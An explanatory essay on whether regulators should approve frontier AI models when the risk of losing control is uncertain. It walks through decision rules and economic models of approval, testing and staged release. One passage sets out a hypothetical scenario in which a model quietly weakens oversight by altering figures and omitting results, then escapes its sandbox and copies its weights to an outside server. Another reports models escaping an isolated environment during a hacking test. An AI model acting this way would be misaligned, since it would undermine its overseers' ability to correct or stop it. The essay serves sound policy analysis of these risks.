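# Approving Frontier AI When the Risk of Catastrophe Is Uncertain

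## What an approval decision involves

Approval regulation forbids a firm to use or sell a product until a regulator has reviewed the required evidence and given permission. The United States regulates new medicines and new aircraft designs this way. Since 2023, some researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies have supported something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One danger that concerns them is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. The regulator would have to weigh large benefits against a possible catastrophe, with little agreement among experts on how likely the catastrophe is.

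### Frontier AI and loss of control

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an influential definition of frontier AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*: highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because someone has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows which are dangerous. They conceded that this wording was too loose for a statute and suggested starting with models trained on more than some very large amount of computation, perhaps 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation, uses a simpler test: a model counts if it is generally capable and close to the state of the art. Leaving danger out of the definition suits an approval decision, because the regulator still has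 to find out whether the model is dangerous.

Loss of control is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", which seems to include failures that people could later repair. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched the literature for a definition policymakers could use and found significant differences even between the European code and the 2025 edition of the safety report, both of which came out of wide consultation. The choice of definition matters for approval because, under the broader one,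 loss of control is more likely and, on average, less severe.

Researchers also distinguish passive from active loss of control. It is passive when people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until human oversight becomes impractical, and active when the systems evade oversight. The decision to approve a single model mainly concerns the active kind, because the passive kind results from many separate choices by many users.

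An example of the active kind could begin when a developer sets a highly capable model to work on the company's research code, including code that shapes and monitors later models. If training has left the model with a strong tendency to complete its instructions, and a shutdown or an update would prevent that, the model may weaken oversight in small steps, such as altering a figure or omitting an awkward result. These changes are hard to catch because in research nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Eventually the model could find a flaw in the isolated environment where the company runs it and copy its weights, the file of numbers that determines its behaviour, to a server that the company does not control. Switching off the original would then leave the copy running. None of these steps requires a model that hates anybody. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have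 people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes them as live concerns among people in the industry.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions that must all hold for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access it needs. A regulator can therefore limit a model's access as well as accept or reject the model.

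### What sets approval apart from other rules

Approval regulation puts the burden of proof on the applicant. To certify an aircraft, a manufacturer proposes a design to the Federal Aviation Administration, agrees with the agency on a set of tests, and runs them on prototypes on the ground and in the air. The manufacturer may sell the aircraft only after the agency has verified the results.

A disclosure duty is less demanding than an approval requirement. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of this risk. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm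 Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that they must also send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the statute sets no minimum standard of safety, and Transformer points out that even if a developer reported an alarming danger, the report would not give the state any power to make the developer stop.

Liability applies only after harm occurs, but a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) argues that this can restrain firms when an innovation is small in scale and its harms are easy to identify. Frontier AI fits neither description well. When AI agents cause harm, especially when several interact, it can be hard to establish how the failure happened and who is responsible. Liability also deters the largest harms least, because no company can pay damages larger than its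 assets.

Voluntary review lets outsiders examine a model before release but gives them no veto. An American example is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). In September six technology companies went further and signed a White House accord that promises internal controls and independent audits but creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories have since agreed to hire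 an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An adverse audit finding would embarrass a company, but the accord would not forbid it from releasing the model.

### When approval could apply

A regulator could require approval before training, before use inside the company, or before public release.

Approval before training is the most cautious option, but it rests on the least evidence because the model does not yet exist. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to obtain an authorization that covers the training timetable, forecasts of how capabilities will grow, and verified security measures. One reason to require approval this early is that once training ends, anyone who steals the weights has the model, even if the developer never meant to use it.

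The argument for requiring approval before internal use is that a model can do harm before it reaches any customer. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models running without their usual safeguards, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database belonging to another company, Hugging Face. This happened during a test of hacking ability, which points to a problem for any approval scheme, since the tests that supply a regulator's evidence can themselves be dangerous. Approval is also harder to enforce for internal use than for public release, because a company can start using a model internally without telling anybody. *Certified Safe* puts such unapproved use first among the problems its scheme would have to solve.

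The most evidence is available at public release, because the model is complete and staff may have worked with it for weeks. But by then the developer has already taken the risks of training and internal use, has spent its money, and wants to sell the model.

OpenAI already divides its own decisions in a similar way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The reviewers answer to OpenAI and its foundation's board, so this is self-regulation, but it suggests that reviews at these points are workable.

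### Two errors and a rule for choosing between them

A regulator can err by permitting a system that turns out to be harmful (wrongful approval) or by blocking or delaying one that would have been beneficial (wrongful refusal).

Callander and Li give an example of each kind of error. The painkiller OxyContin passed all its clinical trials and still works in the narrow medical use it was designed for, yet it led to an epidemic of addiction across American society that trials of individual patients could not have revealed. Their example of a mistaken restriction is FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated radio, told the American communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with existing AM networks and with television. Nobody could test these claims at the time, but the regulator restricted FM anyway, and the public went without a better technology for well over a decade.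 Mistaken restrictions attract less blame because the people who would have benefited seldom know what they missed. A regulator who worries about her career may therefore lean towards refusal.

The simplest way to balance the two errors is a one-shot rule: the regulator decides once, on what she knows now. Let B be the benefit if the system proves safe, H the harm if it causes a catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe. Refusal yields zero. Approval yields B with probability 1 − p and costs H with probability p, so its expected value is

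(1 − p) × B − p × H.

This is positive when p is less than B/(B + H), so the regulator should approve in that case. Equivalently, the regulator compares the expected loss from wrongful refusal, (1 − p) × B, with the expected loss from wrongful approval, p × H, and chooses the decision with the smaller expected loss.

If B = 1 and H = 1,000, the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the system would be good, and the limit on the probability of catastrophe is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At a probability of 0.05%, approval has an expected value of about +0.5, half the full benefit. At 0.2%, the expected value is about −1, so the regulator should refuse the system even though it has a 99.8% chance of being safe.

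| Harm H, when B = 1 | Highest probability of harm at which approval pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

When H is much larger than B, the limit is close to B/H, so multiplying the harm by ten divides the acceptable probability by about ten. Two regulators who agree that p is 0.5% will decide differently if one puts H at 100 and the other at 1,000. Some disputes about AI approval that seem to be about the facts may really be about how large H is. If H has no upper bound, as some people would say of human extinction, the limit falls to zero and no system with any risk could be approved.

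The rule also determines the regulator's default, which is the decision she would make if she learned nothing more. New evidence is useful to her only if it could change that decision. Suppose she starts at p = 1% with a limit of 0.1%. She would refuse by default, and a favourable test result would change her decision only if a safe system were about ten times as likely as a dangerous one to produce it.

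Assigning refusal a value of zero is a simplification. If a rival would soon release a similar system anyway, refusing this one gives up less benefit and prevents less harm. Opponents of an AI slowdown make a similar argument when they warn that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Both B and H should measure the difference that approval makes.

### Why the rule is hard to apply to frontier AI

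The rule needs a value for p, and nobody has a well-founded one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous". Some experts it cites find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experiments have not settled the question. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength of the evidence that they explicitly say is not a probability. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its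 results to hold outside the laboratory, and they doubt that researchers could responsibly run realistic enough tests of the most dangerous properties.

A regulator with a limit of 0.1% needs to know whether p is above or below it. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.01% to 10%, she should approve if p is at the low end of the range and refuse if it is at the high end. When nobody can justify a single probability, economists call the uncertainty ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, and they have developed separate decision rules for it. Individual experts do estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, but their estimates differ widely.

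The decision also depends on whether anyone could undo a mistake. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poison used as antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people, but government inspectors could collect the remaining 234 gallons from around the country. Regulators could not recall a model that had copied itself to unknown servers. Irreversible harm raises H, and it also gives the regulator a reason to wait for better information. A one-shot rule does not account for this second effect.

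The people best placed to estimate p work for the applicants. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it makes its own estimates of the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. It also profits from approval. Even an honest developer might apply the wrong limit. Suppose it would receive the whole benefit of 1 but bear only 10 of the 1,000 units of harm, with the rest falling on other people. Its limit would then be 9.1%, about ninety times the regulator's, so it could sincerely believe a system was safe enough to approve when the regulator ought to refuse it.

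Developers sometimes hold back a model. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". She added that the company has an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. For a regulator, the second remark is cheap talk, meaning advice that can be given without sacrifice and cannot be checked. It may well be true, but a company with a low bar could have said the same, so the remark alone does not help a regulator tell the two apart. Warnings can be cheap talk too, as RCA's were.

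Verifiable evidence is information that the regulator can check for herself, such as the result of a repeatable test. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, run its own tests on selected models, partly to find out whether they can be induced to subvert OpenAI's safeguards. If Apollo found that one model did so in three runs out of a thousand, a regulator with the same model and tasks could repeat the tests and see whether she got a similar figure. Apollo's terms, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, distinguish evidence from advice in much the same way. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Repeating a test confirms only the score. The regulator must still infer whether a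 model that behaves well under test will also behave well in use, and she may need the developer's help to do so.

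## Theory: a regulator who can only listen to developers

A regulator who has no test she can repeat must base her decision on what the firms tell her. Callander and Li built an economic model of this situation, and one of the cases that motivated it is the prospect of humans losing control of machines. Their main result is that the regulator learns less from the firms as more of them compete for the new market, even though competition improves the technology. The paper dates from September 2024, and an October version has almost the same abstract. The publication list on Li's UNSW page, *Dr Hongyi Li*, includes no journal version.

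### The players and what they know

The model has one regulator and n firms. The incumbent leads the market before the innovation, while the entrants earn nothing and hope to displace it. In the simplest version, the regulator either refuses the innovation, which leaves the market as it is, or approves it for every firm at once.

A single number, quality, measures how much a product is worth. The incumbent's existing product has quality S (for status quo). If the regulator approves, every firm, including the incumbent, gets a new product, with quality drawn independently at random from the same distribution. The firm with the best draw takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to its product's quality, while the others earn zero. The incumbent may therefore keep the market and still end up worse off. Callander and Li defend this by pointing out that a new technology can spoil an old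 one, as web pages written by AI have made ordinary search results worse.

The regulator does not care which firm wins. Her payoff from approval is the quality of the winning product, W, minus a penalty Δ if W is below a threshold L. A product below L counts as harmful. The existing product is at or above L, so refusal never does harm.

The game begins with a random draw of all the qualities. The firms see every draw, including their rivals', but the regulator knows only the distribution. The firms then simultaneously send their messages, each recommending approval, recommending refusal or staying silent, and the regulator decides. The messages are cheap talk, and she cannot pay for honesty or commit in advance to a rule for using the advice.

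Games of this kind have many equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which no player would gain by being the only one to change. Callander and Li focus on one in which each firm recommends whichever decision earns it more, and does not lobby if it would earn the same either way.

### Why competition silences the incumbent

With only one firm, that firm keeps the market whether or not its new product is approved, so it wants approval exactly when the new product is better than its old one. The regulator wants the same, so the firm tells her the truth, she follows its advice, and she gets the best outcome available.

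Once there are entrants, the incumbent gains from the innovation only if its new product beats both its old one and every rival's. If an entrant would win, the incumbent recommends refusal and does not reveal the innovation's benefits, however good the entrant's product is. It still never recommends a product worse than the existing one, so the regulator can trust it when it asks for approval.

Entrants have the opposite fault. An entrant earns nothing if the regulator refuses approval, so it recommends approval whenever it would win, whether its product is excellent or harmful. The regulator therefore learns who would win, but not how good the winning product is.

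What she does with the advice depends on her default decision. With no advice at all, she would approve if

(expected value of W) − Δ × (probability that W is below L) > S.

If this condition fails, the regulator refuses by default, and only the incumbent can persuade her to approve. Her only errors are then wrongful refusals.

Extra firms raise the left-hand side, because the best of ten draws is usually better than the best of two. With enough firms, the regulator's default becomes approval. Until then, each extra firm makes approval rarer, because it lowers the chance that the best draw belongs to the incumbent, the only firm she believes. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an entrant has a stronger incentive to innovate than an incumbent because it has no existing profits to lose. In this model, having no profits to lose also makes the entrant's advice useless to the regulator.

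The following calculation from the model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose each firm's draw beats the status quo with probability 1/2, and the regulator is averse enough to harm that refusal stays her default throughout. The innovation is beneficial if at least one firm beats the status quo, which has probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. She approves only if the best draw also belongs to the incumbent. The firms are alike, so that happens one time in n, and the probability of approval is

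(1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

| Number of firms, n | Chance that the innovation is beneficial | Chance that the regulator approves it | Chance of wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 19.4% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10.0% | 89.9% |

With ten firms, the regulator turns down nine out of ten beneficial innovations. The one-shot rule can recommend refusing even an innovation that is 99.9% likely to be good. If every draw below the status quo counted as harmful, the chance of harm with ten firms would be about 0.1%. A regulator who thought the harm ten thousand times as large as the benefit would accept at most a 0.01% chance of harm, and would therefore refuse.

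Callander and Li conclude that if the regulator could set the number of firms, within the range where she would still refuse approval by default, she would choose one and give the incumbent a monopoly. An outsider would probably suspect that the industry had captured her, even though in the model she is only trying to get better information.

No entrant wants to invest unless the regulator will change her default, which she won't do unless many of them invest. If entering costs anything and she is averse enough to harm, no one enters. An entrant might instead launch without permission. Callander and Li read the history of the taxi company Uber this way, since regulators accepted its service only after it had defied them and shown that it worked. Launching without permission would be a bad way to learn whether an AI system can escape control.

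### When approval is the default

If approval is the default, the regulator needs a reason to refuse. When no entrant asks for approval, she can infer that the incumbent would win. If the incumbent recommends refusal even though it would win, its new product must be worse than its old one, so she refuses. In the remaining bad cases, an entrant would win with a poor product. That entrant recommends approval, and the regulator approves by default. She therefore refuses only one in n of the innovations that are worse than the status quo.

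The change from one default to the other can be abrupt. In a second calculation from the model, the draws follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, S and L both equal the distribution's median, and the penalty Δ is 1,000. With eight firms, refusal is the default and the regulator approves 12.5% of the time, but with nine, approval is the default and she approves 99.98% of the time. Adding the ninth firm lowers the chance that the innovation is worse than the status quo only from 0.4% to 0.2%. It also eliminates wrongful refusals and raises the chance of a wrongful approval from zero to about 0.17%.

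These numbers depend on the distribution and the penalty, and nobody knows either for frontier AI, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a recommended number of developers. They do suggest that two regulators with similar beliefs who hear the same advice could behave very differently because their defaults differ.

### FM radio in the archives

Callander and Li find RCA's lobbying against FM radio the most illuminating historical case. For *Rainbow in the Sky*, Slotten (1996) went through the papers of the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and of FM's inventor, Edwin Armstrong. Slotten's history fits the model only in part.

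The case that best fits the model is a 1936 hearing at which the FCC asked the industry how it should use newly available frequencies. RCA had sponsored extensive tests of FM, but its representative, who had been the FCC's chief engineer until a few months before, did not mention them. He later claimed that his general remarks about high-frequency broadcasting had covered FM. The FCC made room for four FM channels and eight experimental television channels. RCA's silence matches the model's prediction that an incumbent will hold back good news about a rival technology, although Slotten warns that the surviving records cannot prove all of Armstrong's accusations.

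In 1940 the FCC gave FM forty channels and permission to operate commercially. Armstrong had disclosed RCA's confidential engineering reports on its FM experiments, and these helped persuade the new chairman, who also wanted to limit RCA's hold on radio. The model does not cover this episode, because it assumes an entrant can only talk to the regulator, while Armstrong could also show it his opponent's test results.

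In 1945 the FCC moved FM to a higher band, which made the existing system obsolete, including perhaps 500,000 receivers the public already owned. RCA and its network NBC opposed the move. The rival network CBS supported it, largely because it wanted to disrupt the existing television system. The most important technical evidence came from Kenneth Norton, an FCC engineer on wartime transfer to the War Department. Using partly secret military data, he forecast that signals from distant stations would interfere with FM in the lower band. The FCC followed him, even though a panel of industry engineers had voted 17 to 3 to leave FM where it was and Norton admitted an error in his analysis. Several commissioners had at first thought the move would help FM by giving it room to grow.

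So the decision that Armstrong denounced as a major engineering mistake was influenced more by the regulator's own expert than by the incumbent's lobbying. A regulator who stops relying on firms still has to make her own forecasts, which can also be wrong.

### Three remedies

Callander and Li propose three changes that would improve the flow of information, mostly for a regulator who cares above all about avoiding harm.

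One is a temporary monopoly. The regulator promises the incumbent that it alone may sell the innovation for T periods, after which the entrants can compete. An incumbent that expects to lose the market eventually must now compare a higher profit for T periods with its present profit for ever. Let Q be the quality of its new product, and let d be the value today of one unit of profit next period. It recommends approval if

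Q × (1 − dᵀ) > S.

If d is 0.9 and protection lasts five periods, the incumbent speaks up only if its new product is at least 2.4 times as good as the old one. This threshold falls to about 1.5 times with ten periods and about 1.1 times with twenty. When protection ends, a better entrant takes over. The entrant then has profits to lose, so the regulator can begin to trust its advice too.

This protection makes the public wait T periods for the better product. The regulator also has to choose T without knowing the qualities, so she will often grant more protection than necessary, or too little to have any effect. Some protection is always better for her than none, and a limited term is better than a permanent one. The scheme resembles a patent, except that it rewards the firm that would otherwise have blocked the innovation.

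Another remedy is to open the existing market to competition while continuing to refuse the innovation. Whichever firm wins that market then has something to lose, which makes it a credible adviser. But the regulator must wait a period to find out which firm that is, and the winner will hide innovations that would displace it, just as the old incumbent did. The winner also tends to be a stronger firm, so its new product is less likely to improve on what it already sells. Opening the market is worthwhile if firms that do well with the old technology tend to do well with the new one. If success does not carry over and the innovation promises a very large improvement, the regulator does better to keep entrants out and listen to the incumbent. An entrant may therefore benefit from selling conventional products first, so that the regulator has reason to listen to it.

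The last remedy is to let the incumbent buy the entrant with the best product. The incumbent then profits from that product and recommends it, and the regulator can believe the recommendation. This gets the best product to market at once, so within the model it works better than the other two remedies. But the entrant cannot persuade the regulator by itself and has no other way to profit, so it accepts a price of zero. Firms that foresaw this would not innovate. Callander and Li accept that entrants would need more bargaining power for the remedy to work, and that an antitrust authority would have to consider a takeover's other effects.

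### A stronger industry may be harder to regulate

Temporary monopolies and takeovers both make the incumbent richer, but in the model it cannot use the money in politics. Callander (2025) addresses this omission in *Regulating AI*, a short chapter without a formal model. It argues that policymakers learn about a technology's harms mostly by watching people use it. As use spreads, the industry grows, and a large industry can block rules it dislikes. Policymakers therefore have to learn what the rules should be before they lose the power to impose them.

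Market size does not translate directly into political power. According to Callander, an industry's power depends on how many voters the firms and their suppliers employ, where those voters are, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money the firms can spend. The cryptocurrency industry, a small employer by most standards, was the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

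A regulator who approves a frontier AI system now, planning to restrict it later if the evidence turns bad, might lose the political support to do so while the technology is still physically reversible. Wrongful approval would then be more harmful than it seemed at the time. A temporary monopoly has a similar weakness, since the protected firm could spend the period lobbying for an extension.

The chapter also describes how politics could help to lock in the earliest way of building AI, even if it is not the safest. The first firms in a market are usually the first to gain influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later firms then have a reason to copy that approach, so that nobody can use the standards against them.

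Callander suggests shielding regulation from the industry by giving it to an independent agency, preferably before the industry becomes strong. Congress could create a new agency or name an existing one, so that firms cannot shop around for a sympathetic regulator. The industry could still capture the agency. Alternatively, policymakers could keep the sources of political power apart, for example by separating the companies with the most money from those with the most jobs and the most popular products.

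The hope is that a divided industry would also reveal more of what it knows. This seems to conflict with the 2024 model, in which more rivals for the new market make the incumbent reveal less. The two ideas can both hold if the division leaves several firms with existing profits to protect, because each then has some credibility. Adding entrants alone would not have that effect. Neither work tests the idea against evidence.

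### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

The result about competition assumes that firms stay silent when they have nothing at stake. Without that assumption, a game with three or more firms also has an equilibrium in which every firm tells the truth. If four firms report that a system is harmful and a fifth reports that it is safe, the regulator can ignore the fifth, so no firm gains by lying alone. Callander and Li set this equilibrium aside because most of the firms in it would be lobbying for somebody else's benefit. That seems fair for companies that pay for their lobbyists, but they also observe that many AI firms, large and small, eagerly take part in hearings and briefings. The truthful equilibrium is still fragile, because it protects the regulator only against a lone liar. Several developers that all expected to profit from approval could agree to report that a harmful system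 is safe.

The model also assumes that developers face no penalty for lying. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies sources that face larger legal or reputational penalties the further their reports stray from the truth. A decision-maker chooses between two actions after hearing from either one informed source or two with opposite biases. The second source can restrain the first, but it may introduce distortions of its own. In the equilibria that Sanesi and Vaccari select, the decision-maker benefits from the second source if that source's penalties for misreporting are large enough. A sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can sometimes do better with one source, so competition does not always help. The paper is about news, but the same reasoning suggests that penalties for false statements would make rival developers more useful to a regulator.

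Penalties work only if somebody can later show that a statement was false. An investigator can find out that a developer never ran a test it claims its system passed. But if the developer puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.05% when the true figure is 2%, nobody can show that the estimate was wrong from a year without a catastrophe.

A less conspicuous assumption seems to me more damaging for loss of control.

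In the theoretical model, harmful products are low in quality and therefore earn low profits. The regulator can trust the incumbent only because the incumbent would lose money on a harmful innovation. But a frontier AI system could be both dangerous and lucrative. Suppose a new system would triple the incumbent's profit and has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, with most of the damage falling on other people. The incumbent would recommend approval, but a regulator that accepts at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be wrong to follow that advice. When a dangerous system is profitable in this way, the incumbent's endorsement is no more reliable than an entrant's.

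The firms in the model also know exactly what the innovation will do. Callander and Li call this a stretch, but argue that the main mechanism still works as long as firms know more than the regulator. If the firms are uncertain too, the incumbent and the regulator have different priorities, because the incumbent looks at the average outcome while she worries about the worst ones. She should then trust an incumbent more when its current profits are high, because it will recommend only something it expects to be better still. A little competition may even help, since an incumbent that expects to beat several rivals probably has a very good product.

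Developers surely know more than a regulator about how their models behave, but it is much less clear that they know more about the probability of losing control of them. If they don't, their advice on that point gives the regulator no information, and she falls back on her default. In the model, having many competing firms improves safety, but shared ignorance removes that benefit too. If a training method that every developer uses has a 1% chance of producing systems that escape control, a tenth developer using it does not reduce that chance.

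Developers might, however, expect to suffer from a catastrophe themselves, which would make their advice partly credible. But a developer that bears only part of the harm would still accept a higher probability of catastrophe than the regulator would. If it would accept up to 9.1% and she would accept only up to 0.1%, its recommendation to approve would reassure her if she had feared 30%, but she still would not know whether the probability is below 0.1%.

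Warnings can be more informative than reassurance, depending on who gives them. A developer that asks the regulator to refuse a system it expects to profit from is speaking against its own interest. But a firm that has fallen behind loses little by calling for a halt, and an incumbent may gain from one.

It is not obvious which AI developer is the incumbent. Callander and Li give the example of internet search, where Google is the incumbent and companies with AI chatbots are entrants. In the market for frontier models, several developers already have sales to protect. The paper's informal discussion of such markets predicts that more firms would be credible, but that each would give information only about its own prospects, so the regulator would have to combine their answers. In Callander and Li's model, approval also opens the market to everyone, whereas the proposals for frontier AI would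 have the regulator judge one developer's system at a time, and the applicant would usually be the firm with the most to gain from approval.

The lobbying record is also mixed. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for AI systems, which Reason, a libertarian magazine, treated as crony capitalism. The Signal (2024) reports that a year later OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied heavily against a California bill that would have set safety requirements for systems costing more than $100 million to build, while Anthropic and Elon Musk supported it. The governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI thus favoured one form of regulation and opposed another. In a version of the model where the regulator chooses among several forms of approval, the incumbent recommends the form that suits it best, even if the public would gain more from a different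 one. That version fits OpenAI's behaviour somewhat better, though two episodes are weak evidence for it.

Finally, Callander and Li exclude innovations for which firms can give the regulator hard information about outcomes. They apply the model to AI because they think its consequences are hard to reverse and small experiments would reveal too little. Armstrong's use of RCA's reports shows that a verifiable document can make a large difference, even against a powerful incumbent. How far the model applies to frontier AI therefore depends on what tests can establish about loss of control and whether the regulator can require them.

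## Theory: a regulator who can demand tests and approve in stages

A regulator can make better-informed decisions if she can order a test with public results, approve a product for a limited number of users, and withdraw approval later. Economists have built several models of a regulator with some of these powers, and in most of them deciding in stages works better than a single yes-or-no decision. The results usually depend on at least one of three assumptions: that a small trial reveals the harm, that withdrawing the product stops the harm, and that the firm responsible can pay for the damage. All three could fail if people lost control of an AI system, so it matters which assumptions each result requires.

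### Why taxing the harm does not work

The usual economic remedy for a product that harms third parties is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the firm for that harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this remedy fails when developers and the regulator disagree about the danger.

In the model, one developer has designed an AI system and can sell it to some or all of the population in each of two periods. Each user benefits, but use of the system also harms everybody, in proportion to the number of users. Nobody knows how large the harm is. The developer bears at most a small part of it and is at least as optimistic about it as the regulator. Any difference in their views is honest disagreement, and only the developer knows how optimistic the developer is.

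The regulator could wait and tax the damage that occurs. If the developer shares her beliefs, it makes exactly the decisions she would want. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little. Consider a system that would earn the developer 1 and cause 1,000 in harm if it proved dangerous. A regulator who puts the chance of danger at 1% expects a tax of 10 and would want the developer not to release it. A developer who puts the chance at 0.01% expects to pay 0.1, so it releases the system.

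The regulator could instead charge the expected harm in advance, using her own estimate. A charge of 10 would stop that developer from releasing the system to everyone, but the developer would still run too large a trial. An optimistic developer expects the trial to clear the system, so it values the trial more than she does. To correct for this, she would have to know what the developer believes. Asking would not help, because the correct charge is lower for pessimists and every developer would claim to be one. A single charge for all developers would suit some average developer and distort the trials of the rest.

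### Release in two stages

The regulator can instead control quantities. In the first stage, she either permits full release or caps the number of users. A capped release is a sandbox, in which a technology can be used up to a set limit while people watch its effects. Britain's financial regulator introduced sandboxes for new financial products in 2015. In the second stage, she reviews the results and either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

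Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy reaches the best possible outcome in their model, even though the regulator never learns what the developer believes. Every developer wants a trial at least as large as the one the regulator would choose, so her limit binds all of them, however optimistic they are. The outcome is best according to the regulator's own beliefs, so if she is far too pessimistic, the policy will reflect that error.

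The size of the trial balances what she learns against the harm done while she learns it. Let N be the population and κ the number of users that would reveal the harm for certain. A smaller trial of m users reveals it with probability (m/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Let Λ be the expected gain per person from being able to decide later with better information, divided by the expected net harm from each trial user now. The best trial has

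m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

users, up to a maximum of κ. With a population of 100 million, κ of one million, α of 1/2 and Λ of 0.01, the regulator should allow 250,000 users, which gives her an even chance of learning how harmful the system is. If she doubles her estimate of the harm from each trial user and leaves the expected gain unchanged, Λ halves. The best trial then shrinks to 62,500 users, with a 25% chance of learning anything. A developer optimistic enough to put Λ at 0.02 would want the full million. If the trial produces no information, the regulator's beliefs stay where they were and she refuses full release.

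When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. The researchers now cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit its Claude Mythos model to selected organizations. But the developer chooses the size of a voluntary trial, and in the paper's model developers choose trials that are too large.

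The two-stage policy works well even when the harm would bankrupt the developer, because it does not rely on anyone paying. To check this, Guerreiro and colleagues cap the tax at the developer's revenue. They find that the two-stage policy still works under the cap, but a tax on actual damage in both periods does not.

Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The best policy is then the one-shot rule, because the regulator gains nothing from staging the decision if she cannot act on what she learns.

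A small trial can also fail to reveal a harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system tries to evade control once in a million sessions. A trial of 10,000 sessions would have about a 1% chance of catching a dangerous system, so after a clean trial the regulator should lower her estimate only from 2% to 1.98%. A cautious sandbox also withholds the access that a system would need to escape control, so good behaviour inside it is weak evidence of good behaviour once the restrictions are lifted.

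The result also depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. This is plausible for fraud or misinformation, where a trial on 1% of the population does roughly 1% of the damage. But a system that copied itself to outside servers during a trial with a thousand users could do as much harm as one that escaped after full release. In that case, a smaller trial would reduce the chance of an escape but not the harm it could cause.

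### What approval leaves to the developer

In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) instead found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and recommended testing combined with liability.

The developer in that version also decides how novel its system will be. More novel systems are more useful, but their harms are more uncertain. A trial on a tiny group of users reveals the harm perfectly, and the regulator then approves the system only if its benefits to society exceed that harm. This rule keeps the worst systems off the market, but the developer still collects the whole benefit of novelty and bears only a small part of the harm from systems that pass, so it builds something riskier than society would want. Requiring tests without requiring approval has the same weakness and also lets the developer release a system that tested badly.

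If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would make the right choices about novelty, testing and release without a regulator's approval. A developer that can pay no more than its revenue is less careful, because part of any large loss falls on others. Compulsory testing largely fixes this. By the time the developer decides on full release, it knows from the trial how large the harm would be. If paying for that harm would take all the revenue, the developer gains nothing from selling and withdraws the system. Because it expects this from the start, it also chooses the right level of novelty. The only loss comes from testing systems that should have been released immediately, and that loss is small if the trial is short compared with the product's life.

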